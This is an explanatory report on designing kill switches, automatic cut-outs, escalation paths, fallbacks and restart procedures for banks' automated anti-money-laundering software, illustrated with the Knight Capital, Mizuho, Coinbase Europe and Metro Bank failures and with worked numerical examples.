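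In late July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the missed server. That function used to split a large order into small ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter used to stop it, and nobody had tested the function since.

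When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending small orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the order-sending software, so exceeding it didn't stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

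Technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff can stop a system before they know what is wrong with it, which gives technicians time to find the fault.

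### Four ways to build the switch

A configuration flag is a setting that the software reads before it acts, such as "automatic freezes for restaurants: off". Staff can change it in seconds without installing new code, and the bank can have a separate flag for each rule, action and customer group. But the fault that causes the wrong freezes may also prevent the software from reading the flag. Knight's reused setting also shows why each flag should keep one meaning permanently and why engineers should delete the code behind a flag they retire.

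Dividing the work between two programs is more reliable. The monitoring software can only request a freeze. A second, much simpler program checks whether the bank currently permits automatic freezes and imposes the freeze only if it does. Staff can withdraw that permission even if the monitoring software malfunctions. The second program is also a good place to count freezes, since every freeze passes through it. It should turn refused requests into alerts so that the bank doesn't lose track of customers who may be laundering money.

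Rolling back to an earlier version keeps the automated work going, which is a great advantage when the law requires that work. But the earlier version must still run correctly. If the bank has since changed the format of its payment data, the old model may misread the new records or skip them. Knight's technicians made things worse by removing code without knowing what would run in its place, so a bank should test the rollback on copied data before every release and record which settings belong to each version.

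Withdrawing credentials is the bluntest method. Monitoring software logs in to the bank's account system much as an employee does, and if the bank cancels the login, the software can't freeze anything or lift a freeze, and perhaps can't read the transactions it is supposed to monitor. Some systems let a login that is already active continue until it expires, even after the bank cancels it. If that takes an hour, software that makes 300 wrong freezes an hour could make 300 more.

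This method does help when the software belongs to a supplier. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, warn that the power to take a system offline often lies with the vendor, and that older contracts typically don't give it to the bank. They work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services and stands to gain if banks worry about this, but a bank can easily check its own contracts. A bank that controls the login can stop a vendor's software from touching its accounts during a contract dispute, but it can't make the vendor fix the software or supply an earlier version.

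### Actions already in progress

Stopping new freezes doesn't lift existing ones. If the software wrongly freezes an account at nine and the bank stops the software at ten, the account stays frozen until someone finds and releases it. Each freeze therefore needs a label that identifies the rule and version behind it. European trading firms must similarly be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for every order.

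Other actions may be half finished. Suppose the software has queued 50 account freezes. If it checks the switch only when it makes a decision, they will still go ahead after a stop. It should check again immediately before it acts, and send the queue to analysts if a stop is in effect. Otherwise a restart could release the whole queue at once. Something somewhat similar happened in December 2020, when Bank of America froze a batch of accounts that its system had failed to freeze for two months.

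A stop shouldn't release payments that the software has already held. Payoneer's automatic releases during backlogs show that such releases can make a sanctions filter useless when staff are overwhelmed. Holds on possible sanctions matches have to stay in place until someone examines the matches, while ordinary AML holds can keep their original time limits. If an instant payment is still being screened for sanctions when the stop takes effect, the bank should refuse it and leave the money in the account.

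A stop on account closures also has to cover actions already scheduled, which are easy to forget. The software may have set accounts to close on Friday, or a separate mail system may be about to send the letters. If the stop doesn't reach the mail system, customers will get letters about closures that never happened.

### A cut-out that counts freezes

A manual switch works only after somebody notices the fault and decides to act. An automatic cut-out trips when a measured quantity passes a limit, so it is much faster for faults that change that quantity.

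In an invented example, a bank's software normally freezes 100 accounts an hour. A faulty release raises this to 400, and all 300 extra freezes are wrong. The cut-out counts freezes in each five-minute window. If freezes occur independently of one another, the standard deviation of the count, which measures how much it usually varies, is the square root of its average. The bank sets the limit five standard deviations above the average:

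- Normal freezes in five minutes: 100 / 12 = 8.3
- Standard deviation: √8.3 = 2.9
- Limit: 8.3 + 5 × 2.9 = about 23
- Freezes in five minutes after the faulty release: 400 / 12 = about 33
- Wrong freezes among them: 300 / 12 = 25
- Wrong freezes if someone finds the fault a day later: 300 × 24 = 7,200

A cut-out that trips whenever the count exceeds 23 has about a 96% chance of tripping in the first full window. If it does, about 25 customers suffer a wrongful freeze instead of 7,200. Without any fault, the count would exceed 23 by chance less than once a year.

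The bank also has to decide how the software restarts after the kill switch trips. Restarting automatically after 15 minutes would be a mistake, because the software would run for five minutes, make 25 wrong freezes and trip the switch again. At three cycles an hour, that would be 1,800 wrong freezes a day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, requires algorithmic trading systems to disable themselves after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns them back on.

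People still need a manual switch for faults that don't change the number of freezes. If the release freezes the wrong 100 accounts an hour instead of the right 100, the cut-out won't trip, but an analyst who keeps lifting absurd freezes may notice within the hour.

### What the cut-out misses

An upper limit can't catch software that produces too few alerts. Suppose the same bank normally gets 100 alerts an hour, and a broken data feed cuts them to 80. The bank needs a lower limit, but five minutes is too short a window for one. The bank expects only 8.3 alerts in that time, and five standard deviations below that is less than zero. Over an hour, the lower limit would be 50, which would catch a complete failure but not a drop to 80. Over a day, the bank expects 2,400 alerts and can set the limit at about 2,155. With the broken feed it would get only 1,920, so the cut-out would trip, but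 a day late. The bank needs a separate average for weekends.

Tripping a switch on software that has stopped raising alerts achieves nothing by itself. The bank has to call someone, return to an earlier version or, if sanctions screening has failed, hold the payments. Ireland's central bank fined Coinbase Europe, a cryptocurrency firm, over more than 30 million transactions that it hadn't monitored properly, which led to 2,708 late reports, according to MEXC's *Bank Sentral Irlandia mendenda Coinbase Europe $25 juta*. A switch that trips on too many alerts wouldn't have helped, but one that trips on too few might have if the failure made alerts drop suddenly. If the failure existed from the start, the firm's average number of alerts would already have reflected it, so the switch wouldn't have tripped.

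A cut-out that counts total freezes can also miss harm to a small group. Say the software normally freezes one restaurant's account an hour, and a faulty rule raises that to ten. Total freezes rise only from 100 to 109 an hour, or about nine every five minutes, so the cut-out doesn't trip. After a day, the faulty rule has left another 216 restaurants unable to pay their suppliers.

A separate counter for restaurants would help. Restaurants average one freeze an hour, so a limit five standard deviations above the average would be six, and a rate of ten an hour would probably exceed it in the first hour. But the bank would then want counters for taxi firms, students and people from particular countries. With 50 such groups, each as rarely frozen as restaurants, chance alone would cause about 36 false trips a year. The bank can tolerate this if a trip stops freezes only for that group, or just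 alerts someone to check.

### The trading rules, and where the analogy fails

Trading rules specify how a stop should work in much more detail than AML law does. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. *Kill functionality* (2017), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, says that a firm doesn't need one button or one piece of software for this and may combine procedures with switches, but that a single decision must be able to withdraw every order or any subset of them.

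RTS 6 also requires controls that act before the kill switch is needed. Firms must block orders that are too large or too far from a set price, and their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Staff may override a block only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, and the risk function must check the order and a designated person must approve it.

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, focuses on blocking bad orders before they leave the broker. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and to catch erroneous orders, such as duplicates. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that March, but neither prevented the failure. Knight's reviews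 had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

Europe's trading venues also have a kill switch. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue must be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request when a technical problem stops the member from deleting them itself. Normally, nobody outside a bank can lift a wrongful freeze in this way. The German banks could halt PayPal's debits because the money had to come through them, but no other firm can unfreeze Duarte's account.

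AML has no counterpart to Article 12, since the AI Act's stop-button requirement doesn't apply to most AML systems. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, but the new version is also non-binding and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, according to Duffus and May.

The trading rules would only partly work for AML, mainly because a trading firm can usually stop trading. It may forgo profits and must still manage the shares it holds, but no law requires it to keep sending orders. A bank that stops screening must also stop making payments or risk paying a sanctions target. A sudden exit can do harm even in trading, so RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

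The losses also fall on different people. Knight lost a fortune within an hour, so it had every reason to want a better switch. When a bank wrongly freezes 7,200 accounts, its customers bear most of the harm, and when it misses laundering, it may never find out. A trading firm can set its limit in dollars of its own money, but a bank has to choose how many wrongful freezes its customers will suffer.

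### False trips and deliberate ones

Real freezes come in bunches, so the cut-out in the example would trip by chance more often than calculated. If freezes double to 200 an hour on a busy Monday morning, the cut-out has about an even chance of tripping within the hour, even though nothing is wrong with the software. Separate limits for busy and quiet hours would prevent many of these trips.

How sensitive the limit should be depends on how much harm a false trip would do. A false trip that suspends automatic freezes for half an hour would prevent 50 freezes. If 2% of them would have been right, like the holds in the first example, one guilty customer keeps his account a little longer, and analysts still receive the alert. That harm is small compared with the thousands of wrongful freezes the stop protects against. A false trip that halts all payments would hurt far more people, so that cut-out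 should require stronger evidence.

A surge in freezes may also be due to more crime. If a gang opens hundreds of accounts with stolen identities, freezes could jump to 400 an hour because the software is working properly. The cut-out would then stop the freezes when the bank most needed them.

Installing a new release for only some customers helps the bank tell a fault in the release from a crime wave. Suppose the bank installs it for a random 10% of customers. A fault would raise freezes only in that group, from ten an hour to 40, while a crime wave should raise them among the other customers too. An hourly limit of 26 for the smaller group would almost certainly trip in the first hour, after about 30 wrong freezes. That is close to the 25 in the original example, but the bank now also has a good idea of the cause. RTS 6 similarly requires a trading firm to set limits before it deploys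 an algorithm, such as on the number of orders and the number of venues it uses.

Criminals could trip the cut-out on purpose. A normal five-minute window has about eight freezes, so a launderer who made 16 of his own accounts look suspicious at once would push the count past 23. He would lose the use of those 16, but he could move money through his other accounts while the automatic freezes were off. This attack is fairly cheap for someone who already buys accounts from students.

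A bank can make the attack less useful by replacing freezes with a milder restriction, rather than with none, after a trip. The second program could hold only outgoing transfers above, say, $5,000 from accounts that the software would have frozen. An innocent restaurant could still pay most of its bills, while the launderer could move only small sums until an analyst reached his file. The bank should keep the exact limits secret and review the accounts that caused the trip before any others. Sanctions freezes shouldn't count towards the limit or stop when it trips, because the bank isn't allowed to lift them.

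### Protecting the switch

Anyone who can turn off a bank's freezes can greatly help a launderer. RTS 6 requires trading firms to identify everyone with critical access to their systems, keep the number small and monitor those people. A bank needs the same precautions, but it also needs enough authorised people to stop a fault at any hour. One compromise is to let one person impose a narrow stop that expires after an hour, and require a second person to extend it. When a stop expires, the system should call a manager rather than quietly resume freezing accounts.

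The freeze limit that trips the kill switch needs as much protection as the switch itself. Raising it from 23 to 2,300 would effectively disable the switch. Staff tired of false trips may do the same by raising the limit a few freezes at a time, much as U.S. Bank's managers limited alerts to the number their staff could handle. Someone outside the unit should approve changes to the limit and compare it with recent freeze counts.

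Every stop should also automatically notify someone outside the unit that uses the software, because even a sensible stop can look like concealment if the people responsible for the controls learn about it from somebody else. Revolut investigated its switch-off after a whistleblower went to the board, according to American Banker. The company never sent its draft letter to the FCA, which then looked into whether Revolut had breached its duty to be open with it, according to The Irish Times' *UK watchdog quizzes Revolut over potential transparency lapse*.

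The switch shouldn't depend on the system it controls. If staff have to open the monitoring software to reach the off button, a fault in that software may lock them out. The switch also shouldn't depend on a login server or network that might fail at the same time.

### Drills

Duffus and May report that about 72% of 230 US banking professionals surveyed by Wolters Kluwer felt least prepared for either kill switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators. Because the figure combines two answers, we can't tell from it how many chose kill switch procedures. Duffus and May also argue that a kill switch exists only on paper if managers won't use it because essential work would stop. A drill is a good way to discover this problem before an emergency.

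A basic drill could start with a simulated burst of freezes on dummy accounts, to see whether the cut-out trips. Staff would then stop real automatic freezes for ten minutes at a quiet time and measure the time between the decision to stop and the last freeze. They should look for queued freezes that still went through, and check that alerts kept arriving. Sometimes the drill should begin with a vague report, such as "customers are complaining about frozen cards", because reports of a real fault won't name the rule that caused it.

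Staff can't test the kill switch for sanctions screening this way, because real payments would go through unchecked. They have to use a separate copy of the system or pause payments first.

RTS 6 requires trading firms to review and test their continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting an algorithm down. They must also test their systems and controls at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Testing under heavy load matters because Knight's monitoring screen lagged when the firm most needed it. An AML switch that works in seconds on a quiet Sunday may take much longer when 400 freezes an hour are entering the queue.

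Drills also carry some risk. In October 2011, less than a year before its major loss, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Similarly, a bank that left a test sanctions list in place after a drill could screen its customers against fictitious names.

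## Working without the system, restarting it and repairing its decisions

When a bank stops its AML software, customers keep ordering payments and the bank's legal duties still apply. Staff have to do the work some other way until the software is safe to use again, and then correct the decisions it got wrong.

On 30 September 2021, the month-end workload slowed the system behind foreign transfers at Mizuho Bank, one of Japan's largest banks, and payments piled up. At about 3 p.m. staff changed the checking procedure so that the delayed payments could still go out that day, but some missed the deadline anyway. According to Mizuho Financial Group's *Regarding administrative actions by the Financial Services Agency and Ministry of Finance* (2021), the bank made no unlawful transfers, but it didn't adequately carry out the checks that Japanese law requires. The finance ministry ordered the bank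 to correct its procedures, the first such order to a bank since 1998, according to *Mizuho's top executives to resign over system failures*.

Mizuho then promised a contingency plan for its AML checks. Mizuho Financial Group's *Submission of report complying with the corrective action order* (2021) lists what the plan would specify, including which payments must go out the same day, the cut-off time for accepting them, when staff switch to the fallback and who does the work. The cut-off time is probably the most useful part, because it reduces the work without weakening the checks.

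### Four fallbacks

An older set of rules can keep detection running but may produce more alerts than analysts can review. In Nahimana and Gaba's test on synthetic payments, simple rules that flagged very large payments and payments between banks in different countries raised about 152,000 alerts and caught 525 of some 1,700 laundering transactions. Nahimana and Gaba's model raised 72 alerts and caught 64 of the transactions. At 20 minutes per alert, analysts would need about 51,000 hours to review the alerts from the rules, compared with 24 hours for those from the model.

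The rules caught more laundering than the model only because the researchers had set the model's threshold so high. The 5% of transactions that the model scored highest, about 71,000, contained 34% of the laundering. The rules needed more than twice as many alerts to find 31% of it. A bank that goes back to old rules therefore needs a way to choose which alerts to read first.

Manual review works for small numbers of decisions. If software normally freezes 100 accounts an hour around the clock, analysts who take ten minutes per decision would have 400 hours of work a day, enough for fifty people on eight-hour shifts. No bank could review two million payments a day this way.

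Holding only the riskiest payments takes less staff time. Suppose that 20 of the 50 illicit payments in the first example are among 1,000 large transfers to new payees abroad. Reviewing those 1,000 takes 167 hours, or about 21 people, and the other 30 illicit payments go through. Similarly, after Payoneer discovered in 2016 that it had paid a bank in Crimea, it temporarily suspended all bank transfers to Russia, according to the law firm Willkie (2023). That must have delayed lawful payments too, but customers could still send money elsewhere.

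Delaying every payment is the safest fallback for the bank but usually the worst for everyone else. If a day's delay costs each customer $1, delaying two million payments costs $2 million. Letting all 50 illicit payments through would cause $250,000 of harm, at the $5,000 each assumed earlier. For ordinary monitoring, the delay therefore does eight times as much harm as it could prevent. This comparison doesn't apply to sanctions screening, where the bank has to hold every payment it would normally screen unless it has a second screening tool with today's sanctions list.

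### Three days off, thirty days behind

Suppose a bank gets 4,000 alerts a day. Its software normally closes 75% of them, and analysts read the other 1,000. The bank finds a fault and stops automatic closure for three days. Its analysts can read 300 alerts a day beyond their usual work.

- Alerts the software would have closed: 75% of 4,000 = 3,000 a day
- Extra alerts after three days: 3 × 3,000 = 9,000
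- Time to clear them: 9,000 / 300 = 30 days

If the analysts have spare time only on weekdays, 30 days of work takes six weeks. Each further day without the software adds ten days of clearing.

A US bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, starting when someone finds the activity suspicious. An analyst who reads an alert on day 30 and finds it suspicious that day could file as late as day 60, or day 90 if she can't identify a suspect.

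So the backlog doesn't automatically breach the American deadline, though a launderer could use his account for three months before the authorities hear about him. Irish law is stricter. Firms must report as soon as possible, and reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough to require a report.

The order in which analysts read the alerts matters as much as how many they read. With the software off, they may not know which 1,000 of the day's 4,000 alerts they would normally have seen. If they read 1,300 at random, about two thirds of the alerts that most need attention will wait. If the fault hasn't corrupted the software's scores, the bank can still sort the queue by them. Otherwise it can use a crude measure, such as the amount of money involved.

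A backlog also tempts managers to restart the software too early, because it could dispose of all 9,000 alerts within minutes. These are the alerts it would normally have closed. Two more days of testing would add another 20 days of clearing for the analysts. Borrowing staff can help. At ten minutes an alert, about 13 extra people would clear the backlog in ten working days, relieving much of the pressure to restart.

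### When to switch it back on

Someone first has to find the cause, and there may be more than one. Coinbase Europe, the cryptocurrency firm that Ireland's central bank fined, relied on monitoring software run by an American sister company. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), the sister company found a configuration fault in August 2021 and fixed it within 15 days. Two more faults affecting the same group of rules remained for another seven months, until they came to light during an outside party's review in April 2022.

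Mizuho had four system failures early in 2021 and published measures in June to prevent more. It had another four in August and September, and the June measures hadn't covered some of the causes of these later failures, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Administrative Actions against Mizuho Bank, Ltd. and Mizuho Financial Group, Inc* (2021).

The bank should then test the fix on past cases, both legitimate and suspicious. If a faulty rule froze the accounts of 300 restaurants, the repaired rule should leave those accounts alone and still freeze the accounts that analysts had confirmed as suspicious. The test needs both kinds of case because software that never froze an account would pass on the restaurants alone. The bank can also use the alerts that analysts read during the stop, because they decided them without seeing the software's answer. Some of those alerts should be chosen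 at random, or the test will cover only the cases that looked worst.

The next step is a parallel run. The repaired software receives live data and records what it would do, but can't act, and staff compare its decisions with their own. The run should include the busiest days. Two of Mizuho's failures fell on 28 February and 30 September, both at month-end, when its systems carried their heaviest loads, so a parallel run in a quiet week might have found nothing wrong. Even a long run can't test everything. For example, it won't show whether the command that freezes an account works, because the software never sends it.

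Restarting the system in stages limits the damage from any faults the tests missed. The bank can restore the most easily reversed actions first, starting with alerts, then holds, freezes and finally account closures. It can also start with a tenth of its customers, as with any new release. The automatic cut-out should be running before freezes resume.

The person who approves the restart shouldn't come from the team that built the system or the unit whose backlog it would clear. The finance ministry ordered Mizuho to have auditors check its analysis of the causes and its fixes. The bank set up a special team in its internal audit department and planned to hire outside specialists. Supervisors can also intervene before a change goes live. In September 2021, after seven failures, the Financial Services Agency (2021) had already made the bank verify its plans for system updates.

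These conditions can conflict with the law if sanctions screening is down, because the bank can't hold everyone's payments for a month-long parallel run. The bank could restart the repaired screening after a short test, run a second tool alongside it for a few weeks, and hold any payment that either flags.

### Undoing what the software did

Restarting the software doesn't correct its earlier decisions. Staff search the logs for everything the faulty version did, and then for later decisions that relied on those actions. Ana Duarte's wrongful freeze, for example, might have raised her risk rating and so led to extra checks or a refused loan. If the software raised too few alerts, the logs contain no record of the missing ones, so the bank has to run all the old transactions through the repaired version.

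Customers with frozen accounts should come first. In the earlier example, the faulty software release wrongly froze 300 accounts an hour on top of 100 ordinary freezes, so unfreezing every account would also give some launderers access to their money. The bank can instead rerun all the cases through the repaired software, immediately unfreeze the accounts it would leave alone, and send the rest to analysts. Any bulk unfreezing should exclude sanctions freezes. Bank of America's filter overturned earlier human decisions that had favoured customers, and the rerun shouldn't do the same.

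Analysts then reopen the wrongly closed alerts and file any overdue reports. A bank can't withdraw a report on an innocent customer, but in the US it can file a corrected or amended one, as Compliance Alliance's *Timing of Initial and Continuing SARs* notes. Staff also have to correct the labels in the training data. If 300 restaurant accounts frozen by mistake stay labelled as suspicious, the next model may learn to freeze restaurant accounts.

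| What the software did | What the bank can repair | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Froze an account | Lift the freeze and refund fees | Wages paid late, or a lost tenancy |
| Closed an alert | Reopen it and report late | The time investigators lost |
| Let a payment through | Ask the payee's bank to return it | Usually the payment itself |
| Prompted a mistaken report | File a correction | Whatever investigators have already done with it |
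| Raised a risk rating | Restore it and review later decisions based on it | Business the customer has taken elsewhere |
| Added wrong labels to training data | Correct them and retrain the model | Harm from decisions the model has already made |

Money is the only redress for much of what the last column lists. If 7,200 customers each lost a day's access to their accounts, paying them $40 each would cost $288,000. Assessing each customer's loss individually would take 7,200 hours, at an hour per customer, and delay the payments. It is quicker to pay everyone a flat sum without waiting for complaints and let customers claim more, and this also reaches people who would never have complained. The letter to customers can admit that the bank restricted the account by mistake, but it must not reveal any suspicious activity report.

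### Coinbase Europe's look-back

Five of Coinbase Europe's 21 monitoring rules compared the addresses in cryptocurrency transactions with lists of addresses linked to crime. The three faults caused those rules to miss some matches. Between April 2021 and April 2022, the firm failed to properly monitor 30,442,437 transactions, which were about 31% of its total and worth about €176 billion. The faults dated from October 2020, before the firm's Irish AML duties began.

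The repair went as follows:

- April 2022: the sister company fixes the last two faults, 21 days after finding them.
- August 2022: it finishes running the old transactions through the repaired rules. They raise 255,125 alerts, and 184,790 transactions need further review.
- May 2023: staff begin that review.
- March 2024: they have finished 93% of it.
- January 2025: the firm files the last of 2,708 late reports.
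- March 2025: staff review the last transaction.

The reports covered just over €13 million and included suspicions of drug dealing, ransomware and child sexual abuse material. About one in 68 reviewed transactions led to a report. The Central Bank of Ireland can't say whether any of the reported transactions was a crime. The firm also closed some accounts that customers had been able to use for too long.

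Coinbase told the press that it had fixed the errors within two to three weeks of detecting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025). That's true, but the look-back took almost three years, including nine months between the rescreening and the start of the review. The rescreening finished late because the Coinbase group chose in June 2022 to put other regulatory problems first. At an assumed ten minutes each, 184,790 reviews would take about 31,000 hours, or a year's work for fifteen people. The actual reviews may well have taken longer, but a company of that size could have hired more staff. When a bank approves a fix, it should also approve the staff and end date for the look-back.

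### Telling the supervisor

Senior managers at Coinbase Europe knew about the monitoring failure by May 2023, but the firm didn't tell the central bank until 21 November, a delay the bank treated as an aggravating factor. The central bank already knew about the firm's backlog of alerts, which the firm had blamed on rapid growth. The fault was a different problem, because a faulty rule never raises the alerts that analysts would eventually read in a backlog. In a questionnaire it sent the central bank in August, the firm again blamed its late alerts on customer numbers and didn't mention the fault.

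In its press release, Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025), the regulator insists that firms report system failures "without delay". The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, puts hours on this for major technology incidents. Austria's financial regulator gives the deadlines in FMA's *DORA*:

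- an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovering it
- an intermediate report 72 hours after that, even if nothing has changed
- a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report

Broadly, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of several thresholds. These include affecting more than 10% of the service's customers, lasting more than 24 hours and costing more than €100,000. A fault that wrongly froze 7,200 accounts would probably qualify if it took more than a day to resolve, because redress alone would cost more than €100,000.

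Software that wrongly closes alerts is a less obvious case because no customer loses service. But such faults tend to last for months and a look-back is expensive, so a bank may pass the thresholds for duration and cost without receiving any complaints. The bank may not know the cost within the first day, but would be wise to notify the supervisor anyway.

Other duties can apply to the same incident. US banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer failure has seriously disrupted service to a large share of their customers. In Britain, a bank that discovers it paid a sanctions target while its screening was down must also tell the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation.

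## Escalation: how a warning reaches someone who can stop the system

An analyst or customer service agent who notices a fault has to get a warning to someone with the authority to stop the software. Duffus and May argue that few banks can say who that is.

### A difficult case and a suspected fault

An analyst escalates a case when she can't tell whether a customer is laundering money. She passes the file to a senior investigator, who may pass it to the reporting officer. Each reviewer needs the customer's full history and time to read it.

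A warning about a suspected software fault has to reach someone who can switch off a rule, because every hour of delay may harm more customers. That person may be an operations manager who has never handled a suspicious activity report.

Banks can miss a fault in the system when they treat each of its errors as a separate difficult case. Suppose a faulty rule freezes the accounts of 30 restaurant owners, and analysts send the files to senior investigators. Over the next week, the investigators correctly clear every customer and close the files. Nobody has asked why the rule froze the accounts, so it keeps freezing others.

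A separate "suspected fault" button in the case system would help by opening a ticket about the software without moving the customer's case. The ticket would list the rule, the version and the times of the freezes. It should leave out any suspicious activity report, because engineers can repair a rule without knowing whom the bank has reported.

### From a warning to a decision

Anyone who sees the software's results, including branch staff and the supplier's employees, should be able to raise a warning. One plainly impossible result, such as a rule for business accounts freezing a child's savings account, or three releases in an hour for the same reason should be enough to justify a warning. The person who raises it shouldn't have to find the cause.

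The manager who receives it doesn't need proof either. Suppose the software normally freezes 100 accounts an hour and reviewers rightly reverse 30 of those freezes, a far better record than that of the holds in the first example. A fault would add 300 wrongful freezes an hour. The manager is considering a one-hour pause in automatic freezes:

- Justified freezes delayed: 70
- Ordinary wrongful freezes avoided: 30
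- Extra wrongful freezes avoided if there is a fault: 300
- Break-even chance of a fault: (70 − 30) / 300 = about 13%

If delaying a justified freeze does as much harm as imposing a wrongful one, she should pause the freezes once she thinks the chance of a fault is above 13%. If the delay does twice as much harm, the threshold rises to 37%. Both thresholds are below 50%, so she should sometimes pause the freezes even when she thinks the software is probably working.

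The table gives an invented timetable for a fault that is wrongly freezing accounts.

| Time after the warning | Who acts | What she decides | If she is absent or does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | The analyst | Whether to pause the suspect rule for an hour | Any other analyst may pause it |
| 15 minutes | The duty manager | Whether to widen the pause | The system calls the named executive |
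| 1 hour | The named executive | Whether to order a longer stop and start the fallback | Her deputy decides, and the pause continues until then |
| 1 working day | The compliance officer | Whether the response was adequate and the supervisor needs to know | The head of audit tells the board |

If an executive doesn't respond within the time limit, authority to stop the system passes automatically to a deputy, so nobody has to decide whether an executive on a flight counts as absent. The deputy needs a working login as well as the formal authority to act.

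If the duty manager thinks the rule is fine but the analyst disagrees, the pause should last its full hour, because mistakenly pausing one rule does little harm. An executive who rejects a warning should record her reason and a date for reviewing the decision. Whoever raised the warning should get that answer and be able to take the matter to the compliance officer.

A warning can reach a powerful executive and still have little effect. FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine for doing too little about warnings over U.S. Bank's alert caps. According to the trade journalist Bethencourt, he also let AML staffing remain "woefully inadequate".

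### Analysts or a named executive

Duffus and May want one named person to have the power to take a model offline, because shared responsibility tends to delay action when speed matters most. An executive can also see the whole bank and knows whether the fallback is ready. But she may be asleep, while analysts are already looking at the freezes. Each analyst sees only a few, though, and a corrupt one could pause a rule to help a launderer.

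Suppose the bank's software has two real faults a year. Reaching the executive and getting them to act takes three hours. The bank's 40 analysts would act within ten minutes, but each would also stop the software by mistake for an hour once a year. By the earlier calculation, a mistaken stop of all automatic freezes does as much net harm as 40 wrongful freezes.

- Only the executive may stop the freezes: 2 × 3 × 300 = 1,800 wrongful freezes
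- Analysts may stop all freezes: 2 × 50 wrongful freezes, plus 40 mistaken stops × 40 = the equivalent of 1,700
- Analysts may stop one rule, which makes a tenth of the freezes: 2 × 50, plus 40 × 4 = the equivalent of 260

Letting analysts stop a single rule is much better than making them wait for the executive, provided that each freeze shows which rule caused it. Letting them stop everything is hardly better than waiting, and the executive can keep the power to order wider stops.

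EU anti-money-laundering law lets each bank decide who can stop an automated system. The AML Regulation that applies from July 2027 requires each firm to make one member of its management body the "compliance manager". That person receives information about material weaknesses in the firm's controls and must fix them in good time. A separate compliance officer runs the controls day to day and files the suspicious activity reports. The firm must give both people the power to "propose" any necessary measures, but this does not include the power to switch software off. The EU's algorithmic trading rules go further by requiring that compliance staff always have either direct access to the kill switch or contact with someone who has it.

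### When reversals add up to a warning

A single override is weak evidence of a fault, since reviewers in the example normally reverse 30% of freezes. A bank learns more from the reversal rate, the share of reviewed automated decisions that reviewers overturn. The bank should calculate this rate separately for each reason code, the label that shows why the software froze an account.

Suppose reviewers have reversed 12 of the 15 latest freezes coded as split cash deposits. If each freeze independently has a 30% chance of reversal, the chance of exactly k reversals among 15 is C(15, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(15−k), where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k freezes from 15. Summing this for k = 12 to 15 gives the chance of at least 12 reversals, which is 0.000092, or about 1 in 11,000.

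If the bank checks one code once a day, using a fresh batch of freezes each time, it can expect such a false warning about once in 30 years, but with 50 codes it can expect one every seven months. The more codes it checks, the stricter the limit must be to keep false warnings rare. Otherwise staff may learn to ignore warnings.

A stricter limit also misses more real faults unless the bank reviews more freezes. The last column below shows the chance that a single batch exposes a faulty rule when reviewers reverse 80% of that rule's freezes.

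| Reversals that trigger a warning | False warnings with 50 codes checked daily | Chance of exposing the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | One every seven months | 65% |
| 13 of 15 | One every six years | 40% |
| 21 of 30 | One every seven and a half years | 94% |

The larger batch is better on both counts, but it takes longer to collect. The rule that wrongly froze ten restaurants an hour, too few to trip the cut-out, would take three hours to produce 30 freezes, and analysts would have to review them as fast as they came in. A bank could call an engineer at 12 of 15 and pause the rule automatically at 21 of 30.

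Each code also needs its own normal reversal rate. If reviewers usually reverse 60% of the freezes under one code, they will reverse at least 12 of 15 by chance about one time in 11. If tired reviewers approve whatever the software did, the reversal rate will stay low however bad the rule is.

When the system fails to raise an alert, there is no decision to reverse, so reversals can't reveal the failure. Staff then have to notice that alerts are missing and persuade someone to look for them.

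### Metro Bank's missing transactions

Metro Bank, a British retail bank, began monitoring transactions automatically on 6 June 2016. The monitoring system received customer, account and transaction records from a separate database, and it rejected any transaction if it had no record of the account. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a date error kept some account records out of the feed. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the system did not receive the account record and rejected every transaction on that account until the record was updated.

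The error affected about 166,000 accounts and more than 46.5 million transactions, worth over £31.5 billion. Metro also failed to monitor records rejected for other reasons, which brought the total to more than 60 million unmonitored transactions worth over £51 billion, about 6% of its transactions over four and a half years.

The system put the rejected records in folders, but Metro had no regular process for reviewing the transactions in them. One team was supposed to correct rejected customer records, but by May 2018 it could fix only about a third because it had no access to most of the others. It also had no procedure for passing those on.

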